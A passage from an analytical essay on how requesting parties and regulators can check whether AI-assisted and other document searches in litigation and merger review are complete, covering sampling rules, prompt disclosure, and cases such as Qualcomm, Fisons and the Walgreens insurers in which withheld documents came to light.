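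By the time of the July order, Uber had produced about 18,000 documents from its custodians' files and described this as a quarter of the total. The FTC therefore expected about 72,000, which it called shockingly low. Uber replied that its estimate left out Slack messages and that the total would be closer to 156,000. Uber's reviewers were labeling only about 10% of the documents responsive, which Uber attributed to its broad keywords and the FTC attributed to the reviewers' narrow idea of relevance.

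The FTC asked for a sample of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked non-responsive, and for a recall target of 85% instead of 75%. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* quotes Hixson's view that there was "no real way to answer that question without data". Hixson ordered Uber to give the FTC 300 non-privileged documents from the initial seed set by July 10, and left open the possibility of ordering Uber to retrain its model. But he refused to raise the recall target, because Uber had to finish its production by July 13 and could not change the target in 11 days.

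| | *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, June 30 | *FTC v. Uber*, July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How the party reviewed documents | Generative AI with no training set | A model trained on reviewers' labels |
| What its opponent wanted to see | Elusion estimate, error rate, number of human checkers | Training documents labeled non-responsive |
| What its opponent pointed to | 204,444 documents under review | A low expected production and a 10% responsiveness rate |
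| Ruling | Refused | 300 documents |
| Main reason | No specific deficiency shown | Only data could show who was right |

Each requesting party relied on a number that looked odd but had an innocent explanation. Hixson treated this as a reason to look, while Beeler drew the opposite conclusion. Differences in the facts partly reconcile the orders. LinkedIn had followed its protocol and answered questions promptly, and the FTC's number was stronger evidence because it came from the reviewers' decisions. Uber's record may also have counted against it, though Hixson's published reasons do not rely on that record. However, the FTC had not identified any missing documents.

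The FTC's request was also more useful. An elusion estimate based on LinkedIn's own labels would not have exposed wrong labels, and without a recall figure, the plaintiffs could not have told whether the search had found most of the responsive documents. But the 300 Uber documents could help settle the dispute over relevance. Suppose Uber's reviewers labeled 10% of all documents responsive and rejected half of the truly responsive ones. About 11% of the rejected documents would then be responsive, or 33 of the 300. If the reviewers rejected only one in ten of the truly responsive documents, about four of the 300 would be responsive. A sample of 300 is easily large enough to distinguish these cases, so it gives an opponent a chance to catch a consistently narrow definition of relevance, which would not show up in a table of the producing party's labels.

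The higher recall target would have helped much less, because Uber would have measured recall against its own labels. If its reviewers rejected half the responsive documents, a measured recall of 75% would mean a true recall of about 38%, and a measured 85% would mean about 43%.

Uber had wanted the sample to come from the model's output. Hixson chose the seed set because it was available sooner and because the responsiveness rate had stayed fairly constant, which suggested that the reviewers had been consistent. Another advantage is that the reviewers had labeled those documents before anyone ordered Uber to show them. But Uber drew the sample itself, and checking a seed set cannot reveal labels that someone falsified later. A judge also could not copy the order exactly in a case like LinkedIn's, which had no training set. The nearest equivalent would be 300 documents that the language model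 had rejected.

### Whether training documents are work product

Uber's main legal objection was that its training documents were protected work product. An old business email is not work product in itself. *Safeguarding the Seed Set*, a 2015 article by John Facciola and Philip Favro, argues that training documents can still be protected because a lawyer's choice and labeling of them can reveal what the lawyer thinks matters in the case.

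Uber cited *Winfield* for this, and K&L Gates' *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017) reads the decision the same way, summarizing it as holding that TAR methods are privileged, "especially the seed set". But Hixson pointed out that Parker had ordered the city to hand over 300 non-responsive documents. Hixson also argued that if labeling a document non-responsive turned it into work product, labeling it responsive would do the same, and no review would ever lead to a production.

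The comparison isn't perfect, because a party has to hand over responsive documents whatever they reveal about its lawyers' thinking, but has no general duty to hand over the rest. A better objection for Uber would have been that the rules entitle the FTC only to relevant documents, but that assumes Uber had labeled the documents correctly, which the two sides disputed.

Work product is a stronger objection to disclosing prompts, since lawyers write them for the case. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) concludes from recent rulings that lawyers' prompts are likely to be protected, while an expert witness may have to disclose prompts as part of the expert's method. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) adds that nobody yet knows how judges will treat what the model writes. Relativity's tool, for example, produces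 a score and an explanation for each document, followed by a counterargument to its own conclusion.

A requesting party may not need the prompt to test the results of a search, so the producing party's lawyers can keep their instructions private. If those lawyers told a model to look only for communications with competitors, a random sample of the rejected documents will probably include internal emails about prices, and a reader can infer the narrow definition from those emails.

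### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

In the copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, the plaintiffs obtained an entire sample of ChatGPT conversations without OpenAI filtering it first. News organizations, including *The New York Times*, wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They first asked for 120 million user conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. It argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to the case and that handing them over would put its users' privacy at risk.

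Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample on November 7, 2025, and refused on December 2 to reconsider. Judge Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. Conversations that did not reproduce any articles were still relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. Wang concluded that the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing confidentiality order adequately protected users' privacy. Stein added that a judge does not have to choose the least intrusive form of discovery.

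OpenAI estimates that at most about 2,000 of the 20 million conversations involved the plaintiffs' works. If OpenAI had run the search and missed half of them, a check of 300 excluded conversations would have had less than a 2% chance of finding any of the missed ones. With the whole sample, the plaintiffs can run any search they like without relying on OpenAI's keywords or labels. They still have to trust how OpenAI drew the sample and removed the identifying details.

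These orders don't create a general right to see excluded documents. The plaintiffs were trying to measure how common something was, so they needed the conversations in which it didn't happen as well as those in which it did. In an ordinary search, an irrelevant email has no bearing on either side's case, so a judge would order its disclosure only to check the search.

### Asking for proof of a gap

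Lawyers call such a check "discovery on discovery", and many judges disfavor it. Beeler took from *Taylor v. Google* (2024), a decision from the same district, the rule that a party that wants to investigate its opponent's search must identify a specific deficiency in the production, not just speculate about one. The Tax Court had ruled similarly in *Dynamo Holdings* (2014), when the tax authorities feared that predictive coding would give them an incomplete response. The judge allowed the search and told them to return to court if they could support their belief that the response was incomplete.

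ComplexDiscovery observes that only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion. The requesting party can still look for missing custodians and broken email threads, or compare the production with documents from other sources. These checks work fairly well against carelessness, because a sloppy search may drop an email and keep the reply that quotes it. But someone who hides documents on purpose can remove the whole thread, and if no copy ever left the company, the other side has no gap to point to.

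The rule therefore protects least against the most careful cheats. If judges order audits only when a gap is visible, a party that leaves no visible gap is never audited, and even an enormous penalty does not deter it.

Sometimes a party gets the evidence it needs by luck. Arnold & Porter describe a case in which an environmental group, the Conservation Law Foundation, told its opponents that its expert had no further material to hand over. The expert's research assistant had already mentioned AI "prompts" in a sworn statement. The opponents had nothing else to cite, but that was enough for the judge to reopen the question.

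Defenders of the rule have several replies, starting with cost. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that AI has not made discovery free, since companies still pay to collect and store huge amounts of data. This is a good answer to the demand that LinkedIn run its tool on several terabytes of files, but a poor one to the demand for an elusion estimate, because LinkedIn was already having people check samples from each category. A small sample is also cheap to review. At the pace of Teva's lawyers, reading 300 documents takes less than seven hours.

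Arguing about the sample may cost much more than reading it. Peck warned in *Rio Tinto* that parties would avoid TAR if they expected to spend more on motions than the technology saved. He also thought it wrong to hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review. But judges could avoid that double standard by ordering the same small sample for every method, and Johnston has already ordered one for a keyword search.

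Defenders of the rule can also point to the lawyer's duty of reasonable inquiry under Rule 26(g). In *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), who practice at a large law firm, advise parties to build a sound process and be ready to defend it. Most lawyers probably take the duty seriously, but it does not help much if the client has deceived its own lawyer. The party whose honesty is in question also keeps the validation records that would show whether the inquiry was reasonable.

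A requesting party might also abuse an audit by reading irrelevant documents to look for grounds for another lawsuit. This is a real danger when the party requests everything the search excluded, and Schneider rejected such a request. The danger is much smaller with 300 random, non-privileged documents, and a judge can forbid the readers to use them for anything but the audit. Parker's private review in *Winfield* exposes even less, but a judge who reads documents alone hears only one side's account of them and has many other cases.

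These replies justify limiting the size and use of an audit, but they don't justify making the requesting party prove a gap first, at least when the sample is small and the opponent has already done most of the work. Hixson's approach seems better on this point because it treated an unexplained number as enough reason for an inexpensive test that could explain it. But it doesn't help a requesting party whose opponent's numbers look normal. To help that party, a judge would have to order some samples without any suspicion, as Johnston did.

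Nobody can tell from the reported decisions how often the "specific deficiency" rule protects a dishonest search. Suppose that ten producing parties hide documents and only two leave a visible gap. Judges might order an audit in both cases, and the rule would then appear to work in the published record, because every opponent with real evidence had been allowed to look. The other eight parties would not appear in that record, except perhaps as winners of motions that their opponents could not support. Many disputes also end in a private agreement or settlement before a judge writes an opinion.

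Even when a judge orders a sample, the public may never learn what it contained. Berman and colleagues discussed the Uber order on August 12, a month after the 300 documents were due, but did not report what the FTC found in them. The FTC's suspicion was probably wrong if most of the 300 were plainly irrelevant, but if dozens were responsive, Beeler's rule would have kept them hidden.

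## Checks that parties and regulators have agreed in advance

A requesting party that negotiates its checks before the search begins does not have to prove later that something is missing. LinkedIn's opponents failed to get its error figures partly because their protocol did not require them. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) states this lesson in its title. Before the search, neither side knows what it will find, although a company may already know about its worst emails.

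### Five texts compared

The Eastern District of Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) comes from an antitrust suit by peanut farmers and adapts the *Broiler Chicken* sample. The *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), from the nonprofit The Future Society and the engineers' association IEEE, is a template for any litigants. The Northern District of California's *Second Stipulated Order* (2025) contains terms agreed between Tesla and the EEOC, which enforces federal job discrimination law. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) summarizes the protocol both sides signed in *James v. Cerebras*, in which authors accuse a chip maker of training language models on pirated books. The fifth text is a model letter from the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice, for merging companies that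 want to use predictive coding.

| Text | Who draws the sample | Who labels it | Blind? | What the other side receives | If the search does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut farmers | Producing party | Its own expert | Yes | All the labels, estimated recall, newly found responsive documents | Talks, more review and a new sample; a judge settles disputes |
| Future Society and IEEE | Producing party | Producing party | Yes | Counts and the sample's responsive documents | The party may need to add to the review |
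| *EEOC v. Tesla* | Open to negotiation | Open to negotiation | Open to negotiation | Enough information to negotiate | Nothing fixed |
| *James v. Cerebras* | Producing party | Producing party | No blinding reported | Prompts, recall, precision and elusion rate | Talks and corrective steps if elusion exceeds 3% |
| Antitrust Division | The Division picks from five random samples | The Division | No | The sample itself | Talks and, if needed, more review |

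Under the peanut order, a party first samples 300 documents from the responsive pile. It then draws a second sample from everything the review rejected, large enough to estimate recall to within three percentage points. But the second sample never has to exceed 2,500 documents, which will often be too few for that margin. In the earlier example of a million documents, 2,500 would give a margin of about five points, and a margin of three would take about 7,700. The order covers both sides' documents and applies to manual review as well as TAR. Like its model, it assumes that the collection is complete.

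The Future Society and IEEE test the keyword cull as well. The party labels 400 documents that the cull kept and 6,000 that it removed. The cull passes if it seems to have removed no more than one responsive document for every ten it kept, and if no responsive document in the removed sample is both important and unique. The review then undergoes a similar test, with 400 selected documents, 3,400 rejected ones and a guideline of 75% recall. A search that barely met both numerical guidelines would have found about 68% of the responsive documents. Labeling all 10,200 documents would take about 225 hours at the pace of Teva's lawyers.

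Under the template's disclosure clause, a party hands over its results if it believes they show that the search worked, but it does not have to report a sample that failed. It could therefore draw several samples and disclose only the one that passed.

The template also keeps training documents private, but it lets the requesting party supply up to 500 examples of its own. These can come from a whistleblower or a related case, or the requesting party can invent them. The producing party may ignore them, but it must disclose whether it did. Supplying examples takes little effort and can direct the search toward a suspected topic. If a company has received an example of the emails its opponent wants and doesn't produce similar ones, it will find it harder to call the omission an oversight.

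The Tesla order sets almost no rules for sampling. Tesla told the EEOC that it might use TAR or generative AI after narrowing the documents by keyword, and the two sides promised to try to agree on a sound way to measure recall if a tool replaced lawyers' review. TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) calls generative AI a "mutually agreed approach" in the case, which overstates a promise to negotiate. Two other terms are firmer. A party that expects to combine keywords with a model must give notice before the keyword negotiations begin, which Teva's opponents never received. And a party cannot withhold a document that it knows, or reasonably should know, is responsive just because its search missed it.

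### Targets that a bad search can meet

In *James*, the party estimates elusion from about 2,400 excluded documents, and the rate must not exceed 3%. That limit can be very lenient, although Kelly Twigger calls it "pretty aggressive" in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*. If only 2% of a collection is responsive, a model that rejected every document would have an elusion rate of 2% and pass. In the million-document example, an elusion rate of 3% would mean 25,500 missed documents in the null set and a recall of at most 68%. The party must also report its recall, so its opponent would notice if it were very low, but the duty to take corrective steps depends on elusion.

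A party can also meet a recall target by finding many near-identical documents while missing much of the rest, as Epic Games noticed in its lawsuit against Apple. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) collects the protocols from this and about two dozen other matters. Apple had produced 3.8 million documents, of which 2.2 million were versions of a single automatic email about changes to iTunes content. Epic calculated that these emails could lift Apple's overall recall above 75% even if Apple had found only 57% of the other relevant documents. If the remaining 1.6 million documents were 57% of that group, 1.2 million were still missing, and Apple would have found 3.8 million of 5 million, or 76%. The final order excluded from the validation any document that made up more than 2% of the collection. Epic could spot this problem because the emails were in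 the production, but it could not have spotted a similar distortion among the excluded documents.

The *James* protocol comes closest to letting a private opponent examine the excluded documents. Twigger reports that under the protocol, a party that filters the same documents with keywords and then a model must disclose this beforehand, compare the results with and without the model, and let its opponent sample what the filters excluded.

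### What a prompt reveals

Cerebras and the authors also agreed to disclosures that lawyers usually resist. A party that uses generative AI to decide responsiveness must disclose every prompt, the model and its version. If it changes a prompt, it has three business days to send a marked-up copy. It may hold back a genuinely proprietary prompt, but it must log that prompt and let the opposing lawyers inspect it in confidence.

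A prompt is more useful to inspect than a seed set because it defines responsiveness in words. In the earlier example about price communications, an opponent would have to infer the narrow reading from hundreds of labels in the seed set, but could find it in a sentence of the prompt before the model had excluded anything. The marked-up changes would also let the opponent ask why, for example, a lawyer had added an exception for informal chats halfway through the review.

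The opponent could test the prompt without seeing any more private files. It could run the same prompt and model on documents it already holds, or on invented emails, and see which ones the model rejects. The results might not exactly match those of the original search, since vendors change their tools often. Twigger wonders whether a party would have to report every update.

The main objection to disclosing prompts is that they can reveal how lawyers see the case, for example by listing the people and code words the lawyers consider important. eDiscovery Today was surprised that the parties did not treat their prompts as work product. According to Twigger, the judges in *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X* protected litigants' prompts as work product. But those litigants had used AI to think through their own cases, while a review prompt determines which documents the other side receives.

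That difference justifies disclosing at least the definition of responsiveness. The definition is supposed to follow the opponent's request, so it should contain little that is secret. A party could keep its strategy notes out of the prompt, in a separate document. This might make the search somewhat less accurate, because a model will find more if the prompt includes the code words that matter, and lawyers who expect an opponent to read their prompts may leave such clues out.

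A party can disclose a fair prompt and still search dishonestly by overruling the model's decisions, keeping documents out of the collection, or running a different prompt. The *James* protocol requires the party to keep logs of its prompts, but someone would have to compare those logs with the disclosed prompt to detect a switch.

### What merger regulators ask for

When companies plan a large merger, the Antitrust Division or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can send them a "second request", a long demand for documents and data. The FTC's *Model Second Request* (2024) asks a company that used TAR how it chose and validated its seed set, how many documents it classed as non-responsive without anyone reading them, and how it checked those decisions. The company must also provide all its recall and precision statistics and identify someone who can testify about the process. The FTC defines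 TAR as any process in which an algorithm limits how many documents people review, a definition broad enough to include generative AI.

The FTC's model second request and the Department of Justice's *Model Second Request* (2025) both require the company to provide a copy of all instructions it prepared for responding, and a description of any it gave orally. The drafters probably meant instructions to employees and lawyers. But a prompt is also an instruction, so the wording could cover prompts, subject to a claim of work product.

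Companies could once describe their tools to the FTC after they finished producing documents, according to KPMG's *Assessing eDiscovery Impact Changes*, but in 2021 the agency began requiring an explanation before companies used the tools. OpenText's *Responding to Second Requests* (2022) reports that both agencies want written notice in advance.

The Division's model letter, which the Future Society and IEEE date to 2018, gives the government much more than any of the litigation texts gives an opponent. The company may not use keywords to shrink the collection, and it must name the lawyers who train the model. Once the model has selected a document, nobody may remove it as irrelevant without the Division's written agreement. This rule removes the step at which contract reviewers lost so many documents in Redgrave's opioid study. The company loses some privacy, because the Division also receives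 irrelevant documents that the model selected by mistake. OpenText, which sells review software, complains that experienced lawyers accept second-request productions in which more than half the documents may be non-responsive.

After the training, the Division chooses one or two of five random samples of the excluded, non-privileged documents, and its own staff read them, usually in less than a day. The staff know that the model rejected every document they are reading, but this matters less than it would for the company's expert, because they have no wish for the search to pass. If the Division and the company then change the definition of responsiveness, the company must add to its earlier production.

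The Division is therefore the independent reader that private litigants lack, and it has a good chance of catching a narrow definition or a badly trained model. It would still probably miss a handful of hidden emails, especially if the company kept them out of the samples by calling them privileged. Choosing among five samples also does not help if the company secretly generated fifty and offered the best five. The letter is only a starting point for negotiation, with blanks for the recall target and sample size.

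### Why a regulator gets more than a plaintiff

A private plaintiff who wants a better check has to persuade the producing party or a judge, and the defendant is often happy to wait. A merger regulator, by contrast, can hold up the deal. According to the FTC's description of the process in Applied Antitrust's *Merger Review Materials* (2022), the agency typically has another 30 days after both companies have substantially complied with the second request. Companies often agree to wait longer. Under the Department of Justice's *Model Timing Agreement* (2026), they cannot close the deal until 60 days after the Antitrust Division receives the last certificate of compliance. If the Division doubts a search, it can dispute that the company has complied, and the dispute delays the merger.

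Both model requests require a complete search of the company, and the company needs written agreement to narrow it. The Division can therefore attach conditions when it accepts predictive coding. In a lawsuit, the producing party normally chooses its own method without needing its opponent's permission, so the opponent can't attach conditions in the same way.

Companies may give a public agency access to irrelevant files partly because they trust it more than a private opponent, but its power to delay a merger seems to matter too. The FTC had no merger to delay in its consumer case against Uber, and it got no such access there. The agency had to ask a judge even for a small sample, eDiscovery Today reported.

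The Division may now use its leverage less often. Its optional July 2026 timing agreement lets it first ask for the documents most likely to decide the matter. Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request* (2026) explains that the Division may close the investigation after reading them. If it does so before the company finishes its search, it will never sample the excluded documents. A company with a damaging email would therefore have a strong reason to keep it out of that first batch.

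### Bargaining and compliance

Twigger, who has practiced law for about 30 years, would never have agreed to the *James* terms and notes that no federal rule required them. Twigger guesses that Cerebras wanted to avoid a series of expensive motions. Its law firm also defends OpenAI, which lost most of its disclosure disputes in similar copyright cases. That explanation is plausible, but Cerebras may also have conceded little, because the duty to disclose prompts applies only to a party that chooses AI review.

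Parties bargain more easily when both have a lot to search. Guha and colleagues note that Rio Tinto and Vale each had to produce documents, which gave them similar incentives. The two companies agreed to show each other non-responsive training documents. An employee suing a large company has few files and little to offer in return. Twigger thinks only well-funded parties could carry out the *James* protocol. The most detailed checks will therefore tend to appear in cases where the requesting party was already well equipped.

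A signed protocol is usually public, but the parties exchange the sample results and prompts in private. The public therefore can't tell how many searches failed their first test, or how often the Antitrust Division has found something important in its samples. The Tesla order does not show whether Tesla later used generative AI.

Breaking a protocol that a judge has signed is riskier than breaking a private promise, because Rule 37(b) allows sanctions for disobeying a court order. But the requesting party has to discover the breach before it can seek sanctions. It can complain if a promised table never arrives, but if its opponent changes a prompt without telling it, it will not know that it is owed a marked-up copy of that prompt.

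## How withheld documents have come to light

A party that withholds important documents sometimes gets caught, with or without a protocol. In four well-documented cases, the other side first learned of the missing documents from a witness, a leak, another lawsuit or its own memory of the files, not from reading a sample of what the search had excluded.

### Testimony and inside knowledge

In 2005, the chip maker Qualcomm sued its rival Broadcom for infringing two patents with products that followed H.264, a video standard. The suit would have failed if Qualcomm had helped write the standard in 2002 or early 2003, because participants had to disclose such patents and license them for free or on reasonable terms. Qualcomm said it first attended a meeting on the standard in December 2003. Broadcom asked for documents about Qualcomm's participation in January 2006, and Qualcomm agreed to produce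 them.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion for Sanctions* (2008), Broadcom's only evidence of Qualcomm's earlier involvement in the standards group was a December 2002 mailing list from the group that included the address of a Qualcomm employee, Viji Raveendran. During the trial in January 2007, one of Qualcomm's lawyers searched Raveendran's laptop for the name of the list and found 21 emails. The legal team decided not to hand them over. Four days later, another Qualcomm lawyer told the judge there was no evidence that anyone had ever sent an email to the list.

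When Raveendran testified, Qualcomm's lawyer asked only whether the witness had read emails from the list. Broadcom's lawyer asked whether the witness had received any, and Raveendran admitted it. Qualcomm handed over the 21 emails at lunchtime but resisted a wider search for weeks. On April 13, according to the trial judge's *Order on Remedy* (2007), Qualcomm produced more than 110,000 further pages. By the end of June, it had found over 46,000 requested documents in the email archives of 21 employees.

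Qualcomm originally produced 1.2 million pages and left out about 300,000. If every page it produced was responsive, it had handed over 80% of the responsive pages. Under the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, that share would count as consistent with an adequate review if it were a recall figure. But the missing pages included the documents that contradicted Qualcomm's case. Qualcomm had found records of the standards body from after September 2003, which did not hurt its case, but missed the earlier ones that did, a one-sided pattern that honest mistakes would rarely produce.

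The requesting parties in *Brown v. Tellermate* had themselves used the records they sought. Robert and Christine Brown sued their former employer, Tellermate, for age discrimination. In June 2012 they asked for its records from Salesforce.com, an online sales database, to show that they had sold as much as younger colleagues. Tellermate's lawyers insisted that the company could not retrieve old records and that its contract forbade it to share them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio explains in *Brown et al v. Tellermate Holdings Ltd. et al* that both statements were false. The Browns knew that any user could look up old records, and Christine Brown swore to it. The judge ordered Tellermate to produce the records, but the company had never saved a copy, and Salesforce.com kept backups for only three to six months. By then, nobody could tell whether the data had been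 altered.

### Leaks and chance

In 1986, a two-year-old suffered severe brain damage after taking an asthma drug made by Fisons. The child's parents and doctor brought claims against the company. Gorham (1994), in *Fisons*, recounts that in the fourth year of discovery an anonymous source sent the parents' lawyer a 1981 letter in which Fisons had warned doctors that theophylline, the drug's main ingredient, could poison children with viral infections. A court-appointed official then ordered Fisons to deliver its theophylline documents. The 10,000 documents it delivered included a 1985 internal memo reporting a dramatic increase in seizures, brain damage and deaths.

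Fisons kept these documents in the files of a different asthma drug and interpreted the requests as covering only the files of the drug the child had taken. It never claimed to have overlooked them. A sample labeled by the producing party cannot expose this kind of narrow reading of the requests. Washington's supreme court concluded that, given the company's answers, no conceivable request would have uncovered the documents.

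Chance has exposed other parties too. Gorham describes a suit over veterans' claims, *National Association of Radiation Survivors v. Turnage*, in which the plaintiffs also learned of withheld evidence from an anonymous letter. In *Gammon v. Clark Equipment*, someone with a similar injury walked into the office of the plaintiff's lawyer on the eve of trial, giving the lawyer reason to believe the company had not produced all its accident reports.

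### A parallel lawsuit and an odd total

The most useful recent case involved technology-assisted review (TAR). A group of insurers suing the pharmacy chain Walgreens for fraud trained a model and ran it on nearly three million of their own documents. In August 2022, they told the court that their production was "substantially complete" at fewer than 18,000 documents. Boehning and Toal (2026) report in *Court Applies Rule 37(a)(5)(A) Fee-Shifting for Discovery Deficiencies* that Walgreens doubted this because some of the same insurers had produced 140,000 documents in a related suit against another chain, CVS. Walgreens then found specific documents from the CVS case that the insurers had not produced in the Walgreens case. The insurers admitted that their model had scored those documents below the cutoff.

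The insurers loosened the model and produced another 280,000 documents by March 2023. The court appointed Maura Grossman as special master to investigate. eDiscovery Today's *Deficient Productions Due to Flawed TAR Approach Leads to Sanctions* (2026) quotes the judge's list of problems: the insurers had narrowed their definition of responsiveness during the review, made simple math errors, and left over 500,000 documents out of the TAR process without reading them. Under Grossman's remedy, Walgreens labeled samples of the insurers' documents using the insurers' original definition, and the insurers retrained the model on those labels alone. This turned up 77,003 more responsive documents by February 2025.

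The production that the insurers had called substantially complete was therefore about 5% of what they eventually handed over. The true share may have been somewhat higher if the later batches included marginal documents, and the insurers accused Walgreens of labeling too much as responsive. But the judge rejected that accusation, and Grossman thought many responsive documents were probably still missing.

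An odd total is weaker evidence when there is no second lawsuit to compare it with. Tellermate first called its documents on employees' performance "unlimited" in number, then produced about 20. After a court order, it handed over 50,000 more pages, but it had found them by searching for employees' names and nicknames, including "Mike", and its own lawyer doubted that they were responsive. The odd total correctly suggested a careless search, but it didn't show that the search had missed anything important. A total would not have helped against Fisons either, because two documents more or fewer would not noticeably change it.

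### Documents on a list

In the FTC's case over Prime subscriptions, Amazon's withheld documents were easier to challenge because the company had claimed privilege over them and so had to list them. If Amazon had labeled them non-responsive, the FTC would have had no list to dispute. Digital Watch's *FTC says Amazon misused legal privilege to dodge scrutiny* reports that the agency said Amazon had wrongly withheld nearly 70,000 documents and dropped 92% of its privilege claims after a second review. The agency said a judge had forced that review, while Courthouse News quotes Amazon's lawyer as saying that the company did it without a court order. Reuters' *US judge admonishes Amazon over disclosures in FTC lawsuit over Prime service* (2025) reports that Judge Chun called the withholding "tantamount to bad faith".

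Sometimes the producing party reports the gap itself. eDiscovery Today's *Technological Glitch in Archival System* (2025) reports that the dating company Match Group gave the FTC emails three months after discovery closed in 2023, blaming a fault in its archive. HaystackID's *Avoiding Harsh Sanctions After Technology Failures* explains that Match had used a different backup system to look for what the archive had missed. Any party could run that check on its own files, but its opponent would have to rely on its honesty to learn the result.

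### Why outsiders could find the gaps

A company controls its own files but not other people's copies or memories of them. An email's recipient also has a copy, and a former employee remembers which records the company kept. Arms inspectors similarly rely on outside evidence, such as intelligence reports and environmental samples.

Such evidence can also persuade a judge to allow review of the excluded files. The CVS documents were the "specific deficiency" that many judges require, and Walgreens got to label samples only after finding those documents.

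Documents that never left the company are much harder to find this way. Fisons had mailed its 1981 letter to doctors, so the anonymous sender could have been an outsider. The 1985 memo was internal, and it surfaced only because the letter led to a wider search. Outsiders can also misremember. Five people outside Qualcomm, including the chair of the standards group and a Broadcom employee, believed that it had played no part in writing the standard.

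### Testing a production against known documents

Rather than rely on luck, a requesting party can routinely test for withheld documents by collecting responsive documents from former employees, business partners, regulators or other lawsuits and checking whether each one appears in the production. It should keep the list secret until its opponent says the search is finished, because an opponent that knew the list could add those documents to the production.

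Suppose the requesting party has 20 such documents and finds 19 of them in the production. If the 20 were a random sample of all responsive documents, estimated recall would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 99.9%. So even a random sample of this size could not distinguish a nearly perfect search from one that missed a quarter of the responsive documents.

But the 20 will almost never be a random sample. Most will be documents that someone outside the company also had, and a dishonest party has little reason to hide those if it expects its opponent to have copies. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 responsive documents went to outsiders and the other 8,000 stayed inside. If the party hands over 95% of the first group and 40% of the second, recall is 51%, but the estimate from the known documents will be about 95%.

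Leaked documents can also bias the estimate the other way, making recall look lower than it is, because a whistleblower tends to leak the most damaging documents, which a dishonest party is most likely to have withheld. A list of only missing documents, like the ones Walgreens first pointed to, proves that there is a gap but doesn't measure its size. Walgreens could have measured it better by drawing a random sample of the CVS documents that also fell within its own requests. Even that sample would probably have overstated the insurers' recall, because it could not have included emails that both searches were bound to miss, such as those written in code.

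The reason a document is missing may be more useful to know than the percentage. If it was left out because the model gave it a low score, that suggests similar documents are missing too, as they were in the Walgreens case.

### What withholding cost

| Case | What surfaced | Delay | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fisons* | A letter and a memo that contradicted the defense | Into the fourth year of discovery | $325,000 |
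| *Qualcomm* | Over 46,000 documents | 12 months from the request to the first emails, 15 to the first large batch | $8.6 million |
| *Tellermate* | Sales records | 11 months from the request | Loss of its main defense, plus legal fees |
| *Walgreens* | Over 350,000 documents | 30 months from the claim of completeness | Nearly $400,000 |

The largest fine probably added little to what Qualcomm owed, because the trial judge had already awarded Broadcom the same legal fees (eDiscovery Law, 2008). Losing the right to enforce both patents was more serious. Tellermate could no longer argue that it had fired the Browns for poor performance, according to Arnold & Porter's *Brown v. Tellermate Provides Reminder of Best Practices* (2014). That penalty fits the offense well, since the Browns could have used the withheld records to test that claim.

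The other two sanctions look small. Fisons settled with the family for $6.9 million soon after the memo surfaced, about 21 times what it and its lawyers later paid for withholding it. In the Walgreens case, reviewing 350,000 documents at MSL's rate of $5 each would have cost $1.75 million. Under the inspection game formula, a $400,000 penalty would deter a party from skipping that work only if its chance of exposure were above 81%. The insurers also failed to recover about $3 million of their own costs, which may deter others more than the fee award does.

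### How often parties hide documents on purpose

Nobody knows how common deliberate withholding is, and the rate can't be estimated from these cases, which are on record only because someone exposed the gap. Four known cases imply about eight in total if half of all such parties are exposed, but about 400 if only one in a hundred is. The known cases also overrepresent withholding that was large or clumsy, or that left copies elsewhere.

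Gorham calls discovery abuse common in large cases and argues that for every damaging document that surfaces by chance, evasion must succeed in another case. That is plausible, but Gorham gives no rate. Fisons's defense offers more striking evidence, because twelve lawyers and academics swore that the company's conduct matched normal practice among local lawyers. They were helping the defense and may have exaggerated, but they evidently did not expect the claim to sound absurd. Taylor's *Sleazy In Seattle* reports that the lawyer defending Fisons and its law firm said the doctor's lawyer "had only himself to blame". The court refused to measure the company's conduct by local custom.

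There is even less evidence about TAR. Guha and colleagues judge that TAR can be abused but that the right review processes can prevent this. In *AI Suppression*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2026) used simulated data to study prosecutors' searches and found that TAR can either hide or reveal evidence that helps the defendant, depending on how prosecutors set it up. They did not estimate how often either happens in real cases.

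Counting exposed cases would not show how many were deliberate, either. The judge in the Walgreens case called the insurers' narrowed definition inexplicable but did not treat it as proof of a plot, and the *Tellermate* opinion left open whether some failures were intentional. In 2008, the magistrate judge in the Qualcomm case found that the company had hidden documents on purpose and that six of its outside lawyers had helped. The lawyers won a second hearing. Over about fifteen months, Qualcomm reviewed another 1.6 million documents, and the lawyers showed that 15 employees had assured them on 31 occasions that the company had not, or probably had not, taken part. In the *Order Declining to Impose Sanctions Against the Responding Attorneys* (2010), the same judge blamed "an incredible breakdown in communication" and sanctioned none of the lawyers.

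## What arms-control inspection learned about undeclared items

A government that has promised not to build nuclear weapons gives inspectors a list of its nuclear material, and the inspectors must work out whether the list is complete. They have tools that no litigant has, including satellites and laboratories that can date a trace of plutonium, and have used them to show that some lists were incomplete. Finding out what was missing has depended much more on whether the government cooperated, or anyone could force it to, than on these tools.

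### Why completeness is harder to check than correctness

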